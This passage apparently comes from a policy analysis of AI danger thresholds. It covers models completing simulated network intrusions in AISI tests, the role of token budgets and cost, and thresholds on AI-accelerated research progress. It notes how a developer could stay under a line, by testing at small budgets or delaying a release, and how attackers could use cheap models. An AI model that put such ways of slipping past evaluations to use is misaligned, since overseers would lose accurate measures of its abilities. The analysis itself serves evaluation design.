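A model can also cross the threshold because testers let it work for longer. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 per cent, with no plateau, when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens. They describe this as growth in the success rate, but the gains must have been in steps completed, because the figure comes from research by Folkerts and colleagues that AISI published before any model had completed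 the attack.

The reported relationship is log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. If a model averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens, a gain of 59 per cent would bring it to about 16 with 100 million, the average for Opus 4.6. If the trend continued, it would reach about 22 with a billion tokens, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview completed with 100 million. At Opus 4.6's price, a billion-token run would cost about $850, which a criminal group hoping to extort millions could easily afford.

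Nobody has shown that the line continues that far for older models. AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may still fail however many tokens it has. But the example shows how a model could record no completions in an official test yet complete the attack for someone who spends ten times as much.

If the rule didn't fix a token budget, a developer could avoid the threshold by testing with 10 million tokens, while a critic could test with a billion and claim the model had crossed it. Both results would be honest. Fixing the budget at 100 million tokens prevents this dispute and makes models comparable, but judging the danger from well-funded attackers still requires results at higher budgets.

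Runs with equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low average suggests that most or all of those runs would fail, but a similarly cheap model with a 3 per cent success rate would complete the attack about twice in 70 runs. A budget in dollars would better reflect an attacker's options, although it would need updating whenever prices changed.

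### A line drawn after models had crossed it

Anterola and colleagues published their proposal on 20 July 2026, three months after the first completions. They already knew which models had finished the attack, at what budget and on which test. A threshold that separates the April models from their predecessors was bound to fit those results, so the fit is not evidence that the rule will work well on the next models.

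Their choice of test matters more than the delay, because AI models keep achieving firsts. AISI says that no model could complete its expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and one had completed Cooling Tower by May. A "first success" rule could have put the threshold at any of these points, which span more than a year, so it still depends on someone's judgment about which test to count.

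Anterola and colleagues chose a test of complete attacks because the damage comes from complete attacks. That reason is sensible, but it comes from a view about how harm happens rather than from the jump in performance. They say the observed change from zero would justify the threshold even if their harm estimates were revised. But if those estimates are even roughly right, the first completed attack comes too late to serve as the threshold for a model with public access, as calculated earlier.

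The line could still have come before some developers reached it. In July, AISI judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks that it had tested, and it got only about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Counted from April, that would bring an open-weight model to the level of Mythos Preview between August and November, though AISI warned that the lag might not hold after jumps as large as those in April. Even so, a line published in July would have given open-weight developers some notice, which matters most for them because they cannot withdraw a model after release.

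### What the higher lines would measure

Anterola and colleagues want further thresholds above the first completion, where models begin to discover vulnerabilities by themselves and where they can break into hardened targets from start to finish. They say much less about exactly where to set these thresholds.

For discovery, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to produce working demonstrations of real, publicly catalogued flaws. The best success rate they report is about 20 per cent. Since models already solve some of the tasks, a regulator could not use the first success as a future threshold and would again have to choose a percentage. The alternative is to look for discoveries outside the test. Anterola and colleagues report that TitanCA, a system of coordinated AI agents, has found 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source software, and they consider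 the discovery line crossed for such software. But a whole system produced those results, so a regulator would have to work out how much of the ability comes from the model and which developer is responsible for it.

Models may not cross the thresholds in a fixed order either. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a less clear lead in finding them. They would therefore track the two abilities separately. A model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at navigating a large network could cross a higher threshold before the lowest one.

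AISI has since produced the kind of test the highest threshold needs. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

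This separation is much clearer than the one in April. The Clopper-Pearson intervals for the two Astra models start at 74 and 72 per cent. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's test would give a *p*-value of 0.003 for the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On these results, regulators who favoured lines at 5, 20 or 50 per cent would agree on how to classify all three models, so they would have little reason to argue about the number. The results still don't show whether ability jumped or rose steeply between Sol and Astra, since AISI tested no model in between.

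It is less certain that Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reservations. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. AISI plans to correct this and test both starting positions. If the Astra models then failed from outside, they would have shown only that they can take over a hardened network once inside, which falls short of a complete intrusion.

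A regulator could have announced a threshold at the first completion of Zero Energy before any model attempted it. This would have answered the complaint about drawing lines in hindsight, but it would not have given anyone time to prepare. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. By the time AISI published the result in December, OpenAI had been treating GPT-6 Astra as Critical for three months.

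On The Last Ones, the rising step count gave some warning of the first completion. A similar count is harder to make on Zero Energy, because a network with no planted route has no fixed list of steps. Testers could instead record how many machines or accounts a model controls when it stops. However, a model that takes over ten unimportant machines may be no closer to the goal than one that takes over two.

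## Worked case: a threshold on the speed of AI progress

The simulated networks measure what a model can do, but for AI that automates AI research, developers set thresholds mainly on how fast models are improving. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model specific paths from automated AI research to harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They expect faster progress to make other dangers worse, since defences may not keep up with each new model and people may find the models harder to understand.

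A threshold on the level of ability would miss differences in the speed of progress. Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 150 on a capability index, and one gains 15 points a year while the other gains 75. If new safeguards take six months to build, the first company's models will have gained 7.5 points by the time the safeguards are ready, and the second company's 37.5. A threshold of 150 treats the companies alike, although the second company's models are far more likely to gain abilities that its safeguards can't handle. Developers therefore look for a trend break, which is a sudden change in the rate of progress.

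Some critics would still prefer a threshold on the level of capability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on GreaterWrong, proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. This threshold is easy to state, but METR's tests would have to improve a lot before it could be used, since their estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were unstable.

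### What the three companies have written

| Company | Speed that crosses the threshold | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The rate expected without significant help from AI | One year |
| OpenAI | A generation's improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
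| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating" because developers used the model | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.2 of its policy. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and its change notes do not mention this threshold. Google DeepMind kept its 2025 wording in the April 2026 version of its framework. OpenAI's wording comes from its 2025 framework, which it has begun to rewrite.

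Anthropic's version 3.0 did not make clear whether "double" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. The difference is large, because twice as much research effort need not produce twice as much progress. Anthropic also replaced the baseline, which up to version 3.0 was progress from 2018 to 2024, with the rate it would expect without AI's help. Unlike the old baseline, the new one cannot be observed.

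Only OpenAI's wording has a multiple as high as five, but the GreaterWrong essay criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or "several months". Google DeepMind gives no number.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds based on ability. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would meet OpenAI's Critical level even if progress had not yet sped up. Google DeepMind has a separate level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It recommends stronger security for that level than for its acceleration level.

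### Why double for a year equals five times for three months

Anterola and colleagues compare the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds by the extra progress each implies beyond the usual trend. If the usual rate is *r*<sub>0</sub> and a company runs at *k* times that rate for a time *T*, then

extra progress = (*k* − 1) × *r*<sub>0</sub> × *T*

The table measures progress in years at the usual rate. The middle row is an added example.

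| Speed | Duration | Total progress | Usual progress | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 6 months | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 times | 3 months | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The result also holds if capability grows exponentially, but it assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies use the same baseline. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold allows twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, five times the 2024 rate is 7.5 times the longer average, and three months at that speed would produce about 1.6 years of extra progress.

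Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version as a common minimum. They reason that a company with a stricter threshold could accept it, because reaching it takes more advanced AI. However, the two thresholds can give very different results for the same company. A company that ran at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without coming near a threshold of five times normal speed. A regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold on extra progress, for example at one extra year's worth within any 12 months. The cases in the first and last rows of the table would then both trigger it.

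### The proposal and its Mythos Preview example

The proposed threshold works as follows:

1. Measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the S-shaped formula described earlier to combine many tests. Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones.
2. Fit a straight line to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. Its slope is the baseline, *r*<sub>0</sub>.
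3. When the company releases a model with its highest score yet, find the latest of its earlier record-setting models that is at least three months older. Divide the gain in score by the time between the two releases.
4. If the result is at least five times *r*<sub>0</sub>, the company has crossed the threshold.

In symbols, with *C* for a model's score and *t* for its release date, the threshold is crossed when

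(*C*<sub>new</sub> − *C*<sub>old</sub>)/(*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>) ≥ 5*r*<sub>0</sub>

The choice of scale matters more here than for a jump, because changing the scale can create or remove a trend break. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles every six months. Measured in hours, its rate of increase also doubles every six months, so it would reach five times the starting rate after about 14 months even though the trend had not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the rate would be constant. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by taking the logarithm of any score that grows exponentially.

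Anterola and colleagues apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from a chart in the Anthropic system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 when it came out on 7 April 2026. Opus 4.6, which scored 152, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 and scored 145. The gain is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.

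The baseline is the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.7. For the ratio to reach five, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, Mythos Preview's gain is 9 points in 61 days, or 53.9 a year, and the ratio is 3.3.

An error of two points is quite possible when someone reads scores off a chart. The next table shows how an error of that size would change each ratio.

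| Compared with | Ratio | Mythos Preview's score off by 2 | One baseline score off by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (134 days) | 2.7 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (61 days) | 3.3 | 2.6 to 4.0 | 2.9 to 3.8 |

The shorter comparison is more sensitive to errors in the scores because the same error is spread over less time. If all four scores were two points off in the direction that raises the ratio, the longer comparison would give 4.4, still below the threshold of five, but the shorter one would give 6.3. The three-month minimum therefore helps protect against error, and the conclusion that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold looks fairly safe.

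It is much less clear whether the model crosses Anthropic's own threshold of double the usual rate of progress. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card, puts Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up at between 1.86 and 4.3 times, a range that includes the threshold. On the scores that Anterola and colleagues used, Anthropic gained 10 points more than the baseline predicts for those 134 days, equivalent to 0.6 years of extra progress. Another gain of that size within the year would have taken Anthropic past what a year at double speed would produce.

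### When one big gain looks like faster progress

The proposed formula compares two models, so it cannot distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. At the baseline rate, Anthropic would gain 6 points in 134 days. If a new technique added 25 points once, the total gain would be 31 and the ratio 5.2. The next model might gain only 6 points again, for a ratio of 1. The three-month minimum does not rule this out, because it sets only the length of the comparison. OpenAI's wording does require the acceleration to last, since it refers to progress sped up "sustainably".

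Results since April suggest that this distinction matters. Anthropic calculated that Claude Opus 4.7, its next release, was about 1 point above the trend of its models up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This is only weak evidence that the speed-up had ended, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not raise the company's best score. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling with Claude Opus 5.5.

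A regulator could require two successive comparisons above the line, but that would mean waiting at least another three months. Pooling results from many companies would provide more data, but even then false alarms are common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports simulations in which a doubling of speed usually became detectable within two to three months, but the method also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average when the speed had not changed. Those simulations included at least 40 models a year, far more than the number of record-setting models one company releases in that time.

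### How the choice of baseline moves the line

Progress had already sped up before anyone proposed the fivefold threshold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curve shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. The paper fits each curve to earlier results and, unlike a change-point test, checks how well it predicts later ones, mainly over the next six months.

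Epoch AI fitted one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. This gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical tests. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

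The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

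This makes the choice of baseline important. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress across the industry rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's capability scale.

| Baseline | Line at double | Line at five times |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 (0.352) | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| After April 2024 (0.689) | 1.38 | 3.45 |

Measured against the earlier baseline, the industry's progress since 2024 has been almost exactly at the threshold for double speed, and it would need to be only 2.6 times faster than now to reach the fivefold threshold. Measured against the later baseline, it would need to be five times faster than now. A regulator's choice of baseline period therefore moves the fivefold threshold by a factor of about two.

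The baseline in the Mythos Preview example mixes the two periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model and Claude 3 Opus was not, so the 16 points between them may include part of the one-off rise that Epoch AI found. If that rise accounted for 4 of the 16 points, the baseline would fall to 12.3 points a year and Mythos Preview's ratio would increase from 2.7 to 3.6. Separate baselines for the two kinds of model would avoid this, but a developer could then ask for a new baseline whenever it changed its training method.

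The choice of tests seems to matter less for long trends. When researchers refitted the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to random subsets of the tests, the slope usually stayed within about a fifth of its original value. That is reassuring about the baseline, but less so about the gain between two particular models, which depends on how well each does on the tests included. Anthropic used its own selection of tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

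### Why the baseline should stay fixed

A regulator might want to update the baseline every year so that it reflects current conditions. Suppose, though, that the yearly gain grows by half each year, starting at 10 points:

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to year 1 | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
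| 5 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Progress passes double the speed of the fixed baseline in year 3 and five times that speed in year 5. It is never more than 1.5 times as fast as in the previous year, so neither threshold would ever trigger safeguards if the previous year were the baseline. Averaging over the previous three years would not help much, because the ratio would settle at 2.1, well below five. Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline period for this reason.

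However, a fixed baseline becomes dated. If companies doubled their speed for reasons unrelated to AI research, such as more spending on computing, they would stay above a threshold of twice the baseline speed indefinitely. The regulator could then set a new baseline, but it should publish the reason and keep reporting speed relative to the old one, because the change could otherwise hide a real acceleration.

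### How late the measure is

Even with a well-chosen baseline, the rule measures progress that has already happened. Mythos Preview could not help with research before it existed, so people and older models produced the gain in its score, and its own contribution can only appear in later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay and argue that companies should readily agree to the threshold because the delay reduces the risk of declaring a crossing too soon. But the delay also makes the threshold a poor warning, because a company that moves to five times the usual speed makes 15 months' worth of progress in the three months before the rule can apply, and another five months' worth in every month the regulator takes to respond.

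Companies can also influence the result by choosing release dates. Suppose a new model is 32 points ahead of one released 134 days earlier. With the baseline of 16.4, the ratio is 5.3. If the company waits ten more days to release it, the ratio falls just below five, and the company can use the model for its own research in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available internally, and suggest that outside auditors may have to check capabilities before release.

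Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own success in speeding up research, alongside tests of the model. It would not rely on such information alone to assess misuse, because outsiders might work harder than the company to draw out a model's abilities. But it doubts that any outsider would put much more effort into AI research than it does.

Such records can give earlier warning, but they usually measure effort rather than the speed of progress. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total effort would be 4.1 times human effort, but nobody knows how much that would speed up research. Progress would be about twice as fast if it rose with the square root of effort, and about 1.5 times as fast if it rose with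 effort to the power 0.3. Shortages of computing power for experiments could reduce the gain further.

### Whether AI caused the break

All three companies' thresholds require AI to have contributed to the faster progress, but the proposed formula measures only the speed. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Double that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A company could get there with 9 times the computing power and algorithms 9 times as efficient, which might be a result of automated research. It could also get there mainly by buying more chips, with 27 times the computing power and the usual threefold gain in efficiency.

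Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether there is a break in computing power at the same time, and whether scores on tests of AI research are also rising unusually fast. The data may not be good enough to separate the causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year, but its estimates run from 0.1 to 0.5, or from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the gain. Even a precise figure would not show how much of the improvement in algorithms came from AI rather than people.

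According to the online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic attributed the faster progress up to that model to human research. In an internal survey, only one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. But it had reached the top of all the company's automated tests of research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that it fell short. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The estimated speed-up might already have been more than double, so that conclusion depended heavily on a judgement about the cause of the speed-up, which outsiders could not easily check.

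Anthropic's wording partly allows for this uncertainty, because automation only has to be a plausible cause. Anterola and colleagues go further and argue that unusually fast progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, since defenders have less time to prepare. The cause still affects which safeguards make sense. Google DeepMind recommends protecting models that speed up AI research more strongly against theft, because a thief could use them to build more capable ones. If the acceleration came from buying more chips, guarding the model more closely would do little to slow progress, and more frequent testing would be a better response.
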